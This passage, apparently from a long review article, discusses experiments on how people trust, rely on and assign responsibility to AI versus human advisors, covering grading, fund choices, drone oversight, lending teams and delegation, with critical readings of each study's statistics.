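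Hüholt and Szech believe that people delegate partly to shed responsibility, and that they adjust their opinion of AI to justify doing so. Participants who could delegate to the AI rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate to a human rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. Since the researchers assigned the groups at random, these ratings are good evidence that the situation changed people's opinions. The change is small (d = 0.17), and it may also have come from participants thinking harder about the AI when the choice was real.

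The reasons people gave in the first experiment suggest that more of them delegated to the AI than to a human mainly because they expected the AI to decide better. The published percentages imply that 68 people delegated to the AI, of whom 30 expected it to decide better and 13 wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 27 who delegated to a human, one expected a better decision and 12 wanted to hand over responsibility. However, people may not always recognise or admit a wish to avoid responsibility.

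In the second experiment, people who delegated reported feeling less responsible, by about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale, and the difference was larger with the AI. People who felt less responsible to begin with may have been more willing to delegate, so this does not show that delegating reduced their sense of responsibility.

### Visible errors and stated accuracy

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose more trust in an algorithm than in a human after an error. The Berlin researchers tested this by giving half of their participants one obviously wrong recommendation, such as a full loan for an unemployed applicant with large debts. The error lowered trust in the advisor in the X-ray and chemical plant tasks, but the researchers found no sign that people forgave the human more readily than the machines. They had excluded 77 people who followed the wrong recommendation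 exactly, so the result does not cover the least critical participants.

People can also lose trust in a human advisor when an AI corrects the advisor's mistakes. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 157 participants to plan a course schedule with a human academic advisor in a simulation. The advisor worked alone, asked an AI to check the plan, or worked with an AI that monitored the session automatically. In half of the conditions, the advisor at first overlooked an invalid course, but all participants ended up with a valid schedule.

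Participants who had seen the advisor make a mistake trusted the advisor less and were less willing to return. Seeing the AI catch the mistake did not increase participants' trust in the AI, perhaps because they dealt mainly with the advisor and the correction drew attention to the advisor's failure. Kim and colleagues also found no significant effect of how the advisor used the AI, but their six conditions had only about 26 people each, so they could easily have missed one. The loss of trust was largest when the advisor worked alone and smallest when the AI monitored automatically.

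Information about an advisor's quality has a clearer effect on reliance. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 346 effect sizes from 17,296 participants in judge-advisor experiments. The average weight on advice was 0.32 when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. Information about quality was the only feature the researchers examined that independently predicted how much weight people gave to advice.

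This matters for comparisons between AI and humans because people can infer an advisor's quality from its label. If they assume that an "algorithm" is accurate and that "another participant" is guessing, they have good reason to follow the algorithm more often. Researchers can reduce this problem by stating how accurate each advisor is, but participants may not believe them. The Berlin participants had all heard that their advisor was more than 90% reliable, and the advisors were right in at least nine cases out of ten. But participants estimated the advisors' reliability at between 75% and 85% on average, and still trusted the human more.

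### Why trust and reliance can differ

In the loan experiment, participants trusted the human colleague more than the AI but departed from the two advisors' recommendations to a similar extent. Someone approving a loan may value a colleague's honesty and willingness to take responsibility for mistakes, and still find the AI's recommendation sensible.

The Berlin researchers' measure of reliance may also have hidden a difference. As in the drone experiment, participants did not answer before seeing the recommendation, so the researchers could not measure how much each advisor changed their answers.

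People are also poor judges of what influences them. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 participants estimated what percentage of the dots in a cloud were moving to the right. They worked with an accurate algorithm, one that overestimated the percentage by about 25 points on average, and one that made random errors. Participants reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one. But the biased algorithm had made their estimates more biased by about as much as the accurate one had made them more accurate, so a questionnaire would have missed much of the biased algorithm's influence.

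Finally, whether people rely on an advisor depends on the alternatives. Hüholt and Szech's participants rated AI's ability to make such decisions below the midpoint of the scale, even when the donation was real and they could delegate to it. Yet they delegated to it nearly twice as often as to another person. Someone can have doubts about an AI and still prefer it to a stranger, or to making a difficult choice alone.

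## When the advice is wrong

Someone who follows an AI's advice more readily than a human's does better when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong. The drone experiment could not show the harm from following wrong advice, because neither expert gave any. A full comparison of the two advisors needs both good and bad advice, since an experiment with only bad advice would count the errors people accept but not the correct answers they would have gained from good advice.

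### An invented example

Suppose researchers give everyone the same recommendations, some correct and some wrong, and change only the name of the source. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong advice followed | 40% | 52% |

People followed more of both the wrong and the correct advice when it was labeled as coming from an AI, so the wrong recommendations alone cannot show whether the label made them less critical. They may have become worse at telling good advice from bad, or simply more willing to follow advice of any kind. Signal detection theory can separate these explanations.

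The theory assumes that recommendations vary in how plausible they seem to the decider. Correct ones seem more plausible on average, but some wrong ones seem plausible too. In the simplest version, plausibility follows one bell curve for correct advice and another of the same width for wrong advice, and the decider follows every recommendation whose plausibility is above a threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures how well the decider can tell correct advice from wrong advice. A value of 0 means that the decider cannot tell them apart at all.

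d′ = z(share of correct advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. The invented figures give:

- human label: 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09
- AI label: 1.17 − 0.05 = 1.12

Discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from wrong, is about 1.1 under both labels. The AI label only lowered the threshold for accepting advice, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Subtracting the percentages would wrongly suggest that people had become slightly less discerning, because the gap between acceptance of correct and wrong advice shrinks from 40 points to 36.

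Whether the lower threshold does any harm depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose that rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right answer and rejecting correct advice always leads to a wrong one, as happens when there are only two options. If p is the share of advice that is correct, the AI label adds 0.08p correct answers and costs 0.12(1 − p). The extra following therefore pays when

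0.08p > 0.12(1 − p), or p > 0.6.

If the advice is right 90% of the time, the share of correct final answers rises from 78% to 84%. If it is right half the time, the share falls from 70% to 68%. The same people can therefore show more overreliance and still make better decisions overall. With more than two options, greater reliance starts to help at a lower level of advice accuracy, because someone who rejects a wrong recommendation may choose another wrong answer.

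### Choosing between two funds

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested both right and wrong advice on a choice between two funds that tracked the same fictitious index. Participants decided how much to invest in each of six periods and then picked a fund. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, and the other charged 6 units per purchase and 3% at the end. However the index moved, the fund with the 3% charge paid more for anyone investing 67 units or more per period, and the other fund paid more for smaller amounts.

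Investors exchanged messages with an advisor before choosing a fund. The advisor was either a chatbot, which the researchers presented as the investor's bank's, or another participant. The researchers randomly assigned each advisor a fund to promote, so about half argued for the worse one. Investors knew that their choice would determine whether another participant earned a bonus, but not which fund would trigger it.

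| Advisor | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ (calculated from the percentages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 64.8% | 0.90 |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 51.2% | 0.82 |
| Financial professional | 82.2% | 61.6% | 0.63 |

The results for the chatbot and the lay advisors were much like the invented example. Investors followed the chatbot more often, whether it was right or wrong, and they distinguished right advice from wrong about equally well with both kinds of advisor. By the same calculation as before, the chatbot's greater influence would improve decisions only if it were right more than about 58% of the time.

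The comparison with professionals is less clear, because only 200 investors had a professional advisor. Greubel and colleagues found no reliable difference between the professionals and the chatbots when the advice was wrong. Part of the chatbot's advantage over lay people may therefore come from how little the lay people knew about funds.

Some investors would have picked the worse fund anyway, as 36% did without advice. Better evidence of overreliance comes from people who invested at least 67 units, because 88% of them chose correctly without advice. Of these investors, 71% still chose correctly when a lay person promoted the worse fund, compared with 48% when the bank's chatbot promoted it. Some may not have understood the charges and just looked for the lower percentage, which happened to be the right choice for them.

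Unlike in a label experiment, the advisors wrote their own arguments, so the chatbot may have had more influence because it argued better, rather than because people defer to the name "AI". To examine this, the researchers had a language model score how persuasive each conversation was. Taking the scores into account reduced the advantage of AI over human advisors from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2. However, the scoring model, GPT-5 mini, had also written the chatbot's messages and may favour its own style of argument.

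### Teachers who checked a wrong grade

In an experiment for *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI grading system had. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair grade.

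The suggested grade was always 5, which was wrong by three points. In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, one answer was correct and the fair grade was 2. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3.

| Suggested grade | Average gap, human label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
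|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they believed an AI had given the grade. The researchers report that the remaining error was 22% larger than when teachers believed the grade came from a human. This figure is the difference after adjusting for teachers' subject, county, age and other characteristics, divided by the average remaining error under the human label. The unadjusted averages differ by only about 14%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

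When the grade was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. Goulas and colleagues report that a combined analysis found a significant difference between the harsh and lenient versions. However, treating the two estimates in the table as independent gives a p-value of about 0.15 for that difference. The evidence that the label matters for harsh grades is therefore stronger than the evidence that it matters only for them.

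Teachers did not correct lenient grades especially well, either. When an AI had been too generous, the average gap was still 1.81 points out of 3, although the paper claims at one point that teachers fully closed it. Some of the gap may be ordinary generosity towards a weak student. No teachers graded the work without a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how much of any gap came from the suggested grade.

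The researchers attribute the asymmetry to harsh graders seeming more competent. Teachers may therefore take a low mark from an AI as a sign of rigour and leave it largely alone, but not see a generous mark that way. In the lenient version, teachers rated the AI about two points below the human colleague for ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, on a scale from −5 to 5, which could have made them more willing to correct its marks.

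### What the mediation analysis can prove

Goulas and colleagues tested this explanation with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the label's effect passes through teachers' opinions of the grader. For each opinion, the analysis multiplies how much the label changed the opinion by how strongly the opinion was related to the grading gap among teachers who saw the same label. In the harsh version, perceived ability accounted for 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for nearly half. These shares add up to more than 100% because the opinions overlap, so they are not separate parts of the effect.

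The researchers assigned the labels at random, so they can say how the labels affected teachers' opinions and grades. They can't be sure that the opinions affected the grades, because the opinions were not randomly assigned. Teachers gave their opinions after grading, and those who had left the mark alone may have rated the grader as capable to justify their decision. A cautious teacher may also respect other graders and hesitate to overrule them without the respect causing the hesitation. Goulas and colleagues accept that their analysis of the opinions is only suggestive and propose experiments that vary the grader's track record.

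The paper is also inconsistent about which grader teachers considered more able. It reports that they rated the human higher in both versions, but then explains the harsh result by the AI's higher perceived ability. If teachers did rate the AI lower, the analysis implies that those with a worse opinion of the grader corrected less of the harsh error, which is the opposite of the proposed explanation. The experiment is good evidence that the AI label made teachers less likely to correct a harsh grade, but the reason is unknown.

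Because every suggested grade was wrong, the experiment also cannot show whether participants were less able to tell good advice from bad or more willing to follow advice. The team's registered follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), is designed to test whether explanations and other cues help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

### Attitudes and missed errors

As a group, the teachers who deferred to the AI's harsh grade were unenthusiastic about AI grading. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5, and they rated its ethical acceptability at −1.33. Most of those who wrote critical comments worried that AI would ignore a student's circumstances, such as illness or family problems. These attitudes would not have predicted that the teachers would correct a harsh grade less when it came from AI than when it came from a colleague.

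The AI label had a significant effect among teachers under 51, those with a master's degree or doctorate, humanities teachers and those who felt confident with technology. It had no significant effect among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science teachers or those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues conclude that likely early adopters of AI are especially prone to accept its harsh grades, but they advise caution because some of the confidence intervals overlap. An effect can also be significant in one group and not in another even when the groups hardly differ.

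In a face-judgement study from Lancaster University, people with more favourable attitudes to AI discriminated less well when guidance came from an AI, but not when it came from a human. In the invented example, by contrast, the AI label only made people more willing to follow the advice. The Lancaster finding raises the possibility that some people also examine the evidence less carefully when an AI advises them. However, researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so people who like AI may also differ from others in ways that affect how well they judge faces.

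### Advice that contradicts the evidence

The teachers' checklist determined the right grade. In many decisions, nobody knows the right answer until later, so researchers need another way to identify overreliance. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) found that people followed AI advice even when it contradicted the information they had and their own assessment, with worse results for themselves and others.

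The team had outlined the design a year earlier in *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023). Participants play a game in which one player either keeps a sum of money or sends all of it to a partner. If the player sends it, the researchers triple it, and the partner either keeps everything or returns half. A player whose partner shares ends up with one and a half times the original sum. On average, the player gains by sending the money only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to share.

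In one round, the player receives advice based on the partner's past decisions. Some players are told that it comes from an expert and others that it comes from an AI language model. If the partner has nearly always kept the money, advice to send it goes against the evidence. A control group plays without advice, which shows what most people would do with the same information. Bad advice can also hurt the partner, because both end up with less if the player keeps money that the partner would have shared.

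Following surprising advice is not always a mistake, because the advisor may have noticed a pattern the player missed. Schreck and colleagues respond that players receive advice only once, so they have no experience suggesting that the advisor's judgement is better than their own. This is a reasonable argument against blind trust, but players may have good reasons from outside the game to respect an expert or a language model.

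The comparison with human advice is less certain. Voorter (2026) reports in a bachelor's thesis, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, that participants in the 2024 study followed ChatGPT's advice more often than human advice, even when the human was an expert. Voorter did not find this difference in a simplified version of the game. The 71 participants, mostly psychology students, each received 16 recommendations labelled as ChatGPT's and 16 labelled as another participant's. The label had no significant effect (p = 0.551).

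Voorter's thesis does little to challenge the original result. Voorter had calculated that the study needed at least 104 participants, and the confidence intervals for how often people followed the advice ran from about 2% to 95%. Also, the human advisor was another participant, so the thesis did not test the more surprising claim that people prefer ChatGPT to an expert.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

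Many experiments force participants to answer, but in real life people can often say that they do not know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this option in five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and let them decline to answer any question. They chose questions that the AI model in the experiments almost always got wrong.

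People in the AI groups could ask for advice in the first four experiments, while in the last one it appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer and the share they answered correctly.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
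|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2, no payment for accuracy | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payment for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no payment for accuracy | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payment for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no payment for accuracy | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, payment for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

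Access to AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment. It also made people much more confident. In the second experiment, average confidence without payment rose from 30 out of 100 to 76, although far fewer answers were correct.

Paying people for accuracy made them more careful with the AI. In the third experiment, they requested advice on 4.5 of the six questions when accuracy affected their pay and on 5.3 when it did not. They also answered more questions correctly when accuracy affected their pay. But even then, people with access to AI declined to answer far less often than those without it.

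Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain these results, because the AI was almost always wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what people know at the time. The researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong, whereas participants may have expected it to be right about films. With payment, answering was worthwhile for anyone who thought the AI had a better than even chance of being right, and without payment a wrong answer carried no penalty.

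The fall in correct answers is stronger evidence of overreliance. Without payment, participants answered 27.5% of questions correctly when they had no AI and 9.2% when they had it. On about 18 questions in every 100, access to AI therefore replaced a correct answer with a wrong one or with none, even though people had enough knowledge or intuition to do better alone. For the other questions, the experiments cannot show whether participants could have recognised the bad advice.

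The effect may also be smaller with an AI that is usually right. The researchers tried the questions on three stronger models, which all failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. The researchers did not test how often people decline to answer when the advice is mostly good. In that case, fewer "I don't know" answers could be an improvement.

None of the five experiments had a human advisor, so they show that people rely on wrong AI advice, but not whether they rely on it more than on the same advice from a person. Marcoccia and colleagues call the deference striking because people usually move only about a third of the way towards someone else's advice. But that figure comes from tasks in which people first make their own estimate, and many participants in these experiments may have had no idea what colour the turtle was. A fairer comparison would be to give another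 group the same wrong answers and attribute them to a film expert.

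## Who feels responsible after acting on advice

A teacher who accepts a harsh mark suggested by an AI has still given the student that mark. How responsible the teacher feels may depend on whether an AI or a colleague suggested the mark, and on how free the teacher was to change it. Researchers explain felt responsibility in at least three ways. Their experiments seem to contradict each other, partly because the researchers asked different groups of people different questions.

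### Diffusion, moral agency and control

The idea of diffusion comes from the psychologists Darley and Latané, who proposed in 1968 that bystanders often fail to help in an emergency because each feels less responsible when others are present. Applied to advice, diffusion predicts that people with any partner, human or AI, feel less responsible than people who decide alone.

According to the moral-agency account, an AI partner cannot take blame. A colleague can explain her reasons, make amends or lose her job, whereas punishing a program achieves little. More of the blame therefore stays with the human, so people should feel more responsible for a mistake they made with an AI than for the same mistake made with a colleague.

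According to the control account, people feel responsible to the extent that they could have acted differently. They should therefore feel less responsible when they have less real choice, whether their advisor is an AI or a human. For example, a clerk who can only countersign a decision made by a program or the head of department should feel little responsibility for it.

Each account needs a different comparison. To test diffusion, researchers must include people who decide alone. To test moral agency, they must compare an AI partner with a human one, and to test control, they must vary the decider's options while keeping the partner the same. All three predictions can be true at once. Someone might feel less responsible with an AI than alone, more responsible than with a colleague, and hardly responsible at all if the AI leaves them no choice.

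### A lending error made with an AI or a colleague

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human partners in four online experiments with 1,801 people. Participants imagined working in a bank team that processed loans, or read about an employee who did. The other team member was either an AI system or another employee. An internal audit then found that the team had made a mistake, but participants did not learn which member had caused it.

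Participants used a slider to show what share of the responsibility fell on them, or on the employee they had read about, from 0 (none) to 100 (all). The table shows the average rating, and d is again the difference in standard deviations.

| Study | People | Mistake | Whose responsibility | AI partner | Human partner | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | Own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
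| 2 | 602 in both versions | Falsified client finances | Another employee's | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | | Wrong file numbers | Another employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans that clients could not repay | Own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 601 in both versions | Discriminatory lending | Own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |
| 4 | | Discriminatory lending | Another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |

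The human's share was higher with an AI partner in all six comparisons, as the moral-agency account predicts. It made no significant difference whether the mistake led to irresponsible loans or only to overtime for another team. (The paper's overview gives 65.6 instead of 64.6 for Study 2, but 64.6 fits the reported tests.) Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance, and Study 1's result would be weak evidence by itself (p = 0.036). The later studies, which used three sliders instead of one, found larger effects.

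In Study 1, participants on average gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility with an AI partner and even less with a colleague. Participants also disagreed more about how to share responsibility with an AI than with a colleague. In Study 3, the standard deviation was 24 points with the AI and 15 with the colleague.

Nyilasy and colleagues describe the effect of an AI partner as strong enough to override the self-serving bias, the tendency to blame others for one's own failures. In Study 4, half of the participants imagined themselves in the team and the other half read about an employee called Jo. Those who imagined themselves in the team gave themselves 8 to 10 points less responsibility than the others gave Jo. Working with an AI instead of a human colleague raised the human's share by 9 to 10 points. The two effects were about equal, so people who imagined working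 with an AI gave themselves about as much responsibility as others gave Jo when Jo worked with a human colleague.

### Why the human's share rises

The researchers think people see an AI as less autonomous than a human, meaning less free to choose what it does. An employee can question or refuse an instruction, while an AI works within limits that other people have set. The human then looks like the only team member who could have prevented the mistake.

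In Study 2, participants also divided autonomy between the two team members on sliders. The employee's share averaged about 71 with an AI partner and 53 with a human one. An AI partner raised the employee's responsibility by 12.2 points, and in a mediation analysis, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 of those points, or about 44%. This analysis has the same weakness as the one on the Greek teachers' opinions, because participants rated autonomy only after dividing responsibility.

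Two other explanations had less support. One was that working with an AI threatens people's self-worth, so they compensate by accepting responsibility for mistakes. But participants in Study 3 felt no more threatened by an AI partner than by a colleague, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility. The other was that people see less of a mind in an AI. Participants did rate an AI's mental abilities lower than a colleague's (about 3.6 out of 7, compared with 4.6 to 5.0), but these ratings did not predict how they divided the responsibility.

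If autonomy explains the result, describing the AI differently should change it. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect might reverse if the bank gave the AI broad authority or tied the employee to a fixed procedure. None of these studies tested autonomy experimentally, so it remains only a plausible explanation.

### What a slider can hide

When people use a slider to divide responsibility between themselves and a partner, holding the partner less responsible raises their own share, even if they feel no more responsible than before. The drone operators in the 2022 experiment rated each party separately. They felt equally responsible whether the expert was a human or an AI, but they rated the human expert's responsibility at 4.39 out of 7 and the AI's at 2.64.

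Suppose that an operator rated their own responsibility at 5 with either expert. Their share of the two ratings would be:

- with the human expert: 5 / (5 + 4.39) = 53%
- with the AI: 5 / (5 + 2.64) = 65%

The operator's share rises by 12 points, about as much as in the bank studies, although their felt responsibility has not changed. The 5 is invented, but the calculation shows that the two sets of results may be compatible. The bank studies are good evidence that people assign an AI less responsibility than a colleague, but weaker evidence that people feel more responsible themselves.

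The slider also left out everyone else, so the bank's participants, unlike the drone operators, could not blame a developer or a manager. Anyone who held the developer responsible had to assign that responsibility to the AI or the human.

Nyilasy and colleagues regard an equal split as the correct answer because the story contained no evidence against either partner. This is debatable, since a participant who thinks a program cannot be responsible for anything could consistently move the slider all the way to the human, at least when the human and the program are the only options.

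### Overseeing a drone with one action left

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) kept the partner the same and varied how much choice people had. In their simulation, 274 people oversaw an autonomous delivery drone. They watched ten 40-second flights, each of which ran into a critical situation such as bad weather. Six possible actions then appeared on screen, and participants had up to seven seconds to select one or reject them all.

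A simulated AI blocked actions it classed as unsafe. Some participants could choose from all six actions, and others from four, two or one. In the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

People with only one permitted action, and therefore no choice, felt less responsible than those in every other group. The effect was large, as the reported test implies that the number of permitted actions accounted for about 35% of the variation in the ranked ratings. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four and six permitted actions.

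Participants offered only one action also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and agreed less that they had understood or could have foreseen it. They could reject the action, but Faas and colleagues doubt that this was a real alternative, because doing nothing would not have resolved the situation. Across all groups, participants rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions.

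In the first nine flights, the AI's restriction made people more accurate only when it removed five of the six actions, leaving them no choice. This also made them less inclined to feel responsible. Removing two or four actions did not significantly improve accuracy.

It is less clear whether people who felt less responsible held the AI or its developer more responsible. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between the groups. According to the paper's abstract, neither did ratings of the AI, but the results include a significant difference between people with one action and people with six.

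### When the support was wrong

The tenth flight shows how people felt after the AI had left them without a safe action, but not how the AI's error affected them, because everyone experienced the same crash. Measuring the error's effect would require another group whose drone crashed even though the AI's support was correct, for example because the overseer had picked the wrong one of two permitted actions.

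Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible when they have a meaningful choice. However, nobody had one in the flight that participants were rating, because the crash could not be prevented whether a person had one action or six. Those with several actions could still believe that another would have worked. Their felt responsibility seems to have depended on how much choice they appeared to have, which may be a problem for anyone who relies on overseers' sense of responsibility to check that their role is genuine.

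Participants' experience in the earlier flights may also have contributed. People with several actions to choose from had sometimes chosen badly and crashed, so they had reason to suspect they were at fault again. People with only one action could have failed only by rejecting it. The researchers could separate these explanations by asking people to rate a crash on their first flight.

The experiment supports the control account only when the partner is an AI. No group had a human supervisor who blocked the same actions, so the experiment cannot show whether people respond to a loss of choice in the same way "whoever the partner is".

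### How observers judge someone else

In several experiments, people judged a fictional decision-maker. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave 300 adults a story about a sentencing recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating information. Participants rated how responsible the human reviewer and the AI in the story were, on scales from 1 to 7. They did not recommend a sentence or use an AI themselves.

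| The AI's role | The reviewer's role | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | Assessed the evidence independently | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Recommended a decision with reasons | Could inspect the evidence and revise or reject the recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | Mainly checked for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

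As the AI's role grew, observers held the reviewer less responsible and the AI more responsible. In the last version they held the AI more responsible than the human, which does not fit a strict view that people never blame an AI. From the first version to the last, the AI's responsibility rating rose by 2.77 points while the reviewer's fell by only 1.69, which shows that people do not simply divide a fixed amount of responsibility.

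The stories changed the AI's role, the reviewer's authority and how easily the reviewer could intervene all at once, so it is unclear whether the reviewer's responsibility rating fell because an AI was more involved or because the reviewer had less to decide. Participants who rated the reviewer as having more control also assigned more responsibility, but the story had told them how much control the reviewer had. Liu and Li warn against treating the control ratings as a separate cause. Their responsibility scale also combines blame, accountability and the duty to prevent errors, so it does not measure legal liability.

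### An assistant that people call a tool

Observers may hold a person less responsible when an AI is involved, even if the AI only gives a warning. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver whose AI assistant was either active or inactive. People would be expected to divide responsibility between the assistant and the driver if they saw the assistant as an agent, but to hold the driver at least as responsible as when it was inactive if they saw it as a tool, since a driver who receives a warning knows more.

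Participants rated the driver and the assistant on a scale from −100 to 100. When the assistant was active, they rated the driver 28 points lower and the assistant 47 points higher after a crash. When the driver avoided a crash, they rated the driver 43 points lower and the assistant 137 points higher. Whether the assistant spoke or made the steering wheel vibrate made no difference.

Participants therefore divided responsibility as if the assistant were an agent, but called it a tool when asked directly. They gave it much more credit for a safe outcome than blame for a crash. After a crash, they rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant, but when the driver stayed safe, they rated the two about equally.

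To test whether this depended on AI, Longin and colleagues gave the crash story to another 194 people and described the assistant as a device without AI. These participants did not hold the device more responsible when it was active. The contrast with the AI assistant is good evidence that the AI label affects how much responsibility people assign to the assistant itself.

The evidence about the driver is less clear. The driver's rating still fell by 17 points when the device without AI was active. The researchers report no effect because their regression gave a p-value of 0.156. However, the confidence interval for the difference between the averages runs from 6 to 29 points, which excludes zero. If the two experiments are independent, the difference between falls of 28 and 17 points could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2). People may hold a driver less responsible when a warning system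 is active, whether or not it uses AI.

### Giving the AI a name and a hobby

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, examined whether people blame an AI more if they think it has a mind. In one experiment, 101 people read about a system that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. Half were told only that the system was an AI, while the others were told that it was called Tony, had "situational awareness" and liked to play the guitar. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility among five parties.

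| Party | Plain AI | Humanlike AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Team that made the final decisions with the algorithm | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Programmer | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Government | 11.2% | 11.1% |

The humanlike description nearly doubled the AI's share, though from a very low level. The company's share fell by about six points, and the share of the people making the final decisions hardly changed. Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. In two-tailed tests, the p-values of 0.04 for the AI and 0.045 for the company would be about twice as large, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

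An earlier experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that people blame an AI more when it is humanlike. Its 163 participants rated separately how much each party was at fault, from 1 to 7. The humanlike AI's average rating was 3.03 and the plain one's was 2.36 (p = 0.02). Participants did not hold the programmer, the company or the government less at fault when the AI was humanlike, and the average ratings for all three were slightly higher.

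So people may blame an AI more without blaming any human less, and the company's share could have fallen partly because the shares had to add up to 100%. It is also unclear how much Joo's result conflicts with the bank studies, in which perceived mind did not explain how people divided responsibility. Joo deliberately made the AI seem more human, and the share that fell most belonged to a distant company rather than to the people who made the decision.

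### Why people hand decisions to experts

Participants in these experiments had to accept the partner the researchers assigned. In practice, people can sometimes hand the decision over completely. Hüholt and Szech suspected that people do this partly to escape responsibility. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* (Bao, Edelson and Hare, 2026) offers another explanation, that people become less sure of themselves when they decide for others.

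Participants in Zurich first got to know three strangers through introductions and two team games. Each then worked alone, judging which of two circles contained more dots. A correct answer could earn money for the participant alone in some trials, and the same amount for each of the four group members in others. Participants also reported how confident they were, under payment rules that rewarded honest reports.

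Participants were equally accurate when deciding for themselves and for the group, but less confident when deciding for the group. The same was true in a version with another 108 people who received feedback after every answer and could see that they did equally well in both cases. Higher stakes did not explain the difference. When the researchers quadrupled the reward in a version without groups, people took longer to decide but were no less confident.

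In the delegation task, 117 people could choose a circle themselves or leave the choice to a panel of experts. The screen showed whether the panel was right 90% or 70% of the time. To get the most correct answers, participants should delegate whenever the experts are more likely to be right than they are. For example, someone who is 80% sure of their own choice should delegate to the 90% panel but not to the 70% panel.

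Participants delegated to the 90% experts more often when deciding for the group than for themselves, but showed no reliable difference with the 70% experts. One likely reason is that participants were often more than 70% sure of an answer, so a small loss of confidence would not have made the 70% experts worth choosing. Bao and colleagues' model of delegation reproduced the increase for the 90% experts when they used the measured confidence and kept people's general preference for delegating the same.

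Despite this responsibility aversion, participants preferred to keep control. On average, they delegated less than their own confidence justified, whether they were deciding for themselves or for the group. As a result, they got fewer answers right and ended up with less money.

Lower confidence and fear of blame are hard to separate in this study. Participants knew that the experimenters would announce their group results in front of the other members, and that decisions they left to the experts would not count towards their announced accuracy. Bao and colleagues accept that expecting blame or guilt may have made people less confident. In a survey, 241 of 316 participants said they felt more responsible when deciding for the group. But those who reported no difference were also less confident in group trials, so a conscious feeling of responsibility probably does not fully explain the lower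 confidence.

The researchers did not describe the experts as AI, so the results cannot show whether people would rather delegate to a machine. The results suggest that people who delegate a decision they are making for others may do so because they doubt their own judgement, rather than to have someone else to blame.

### Fitting the accounts together

The studies differ in whose responsibility people rated, whether anyone had made a decision, and what the researchers changed.

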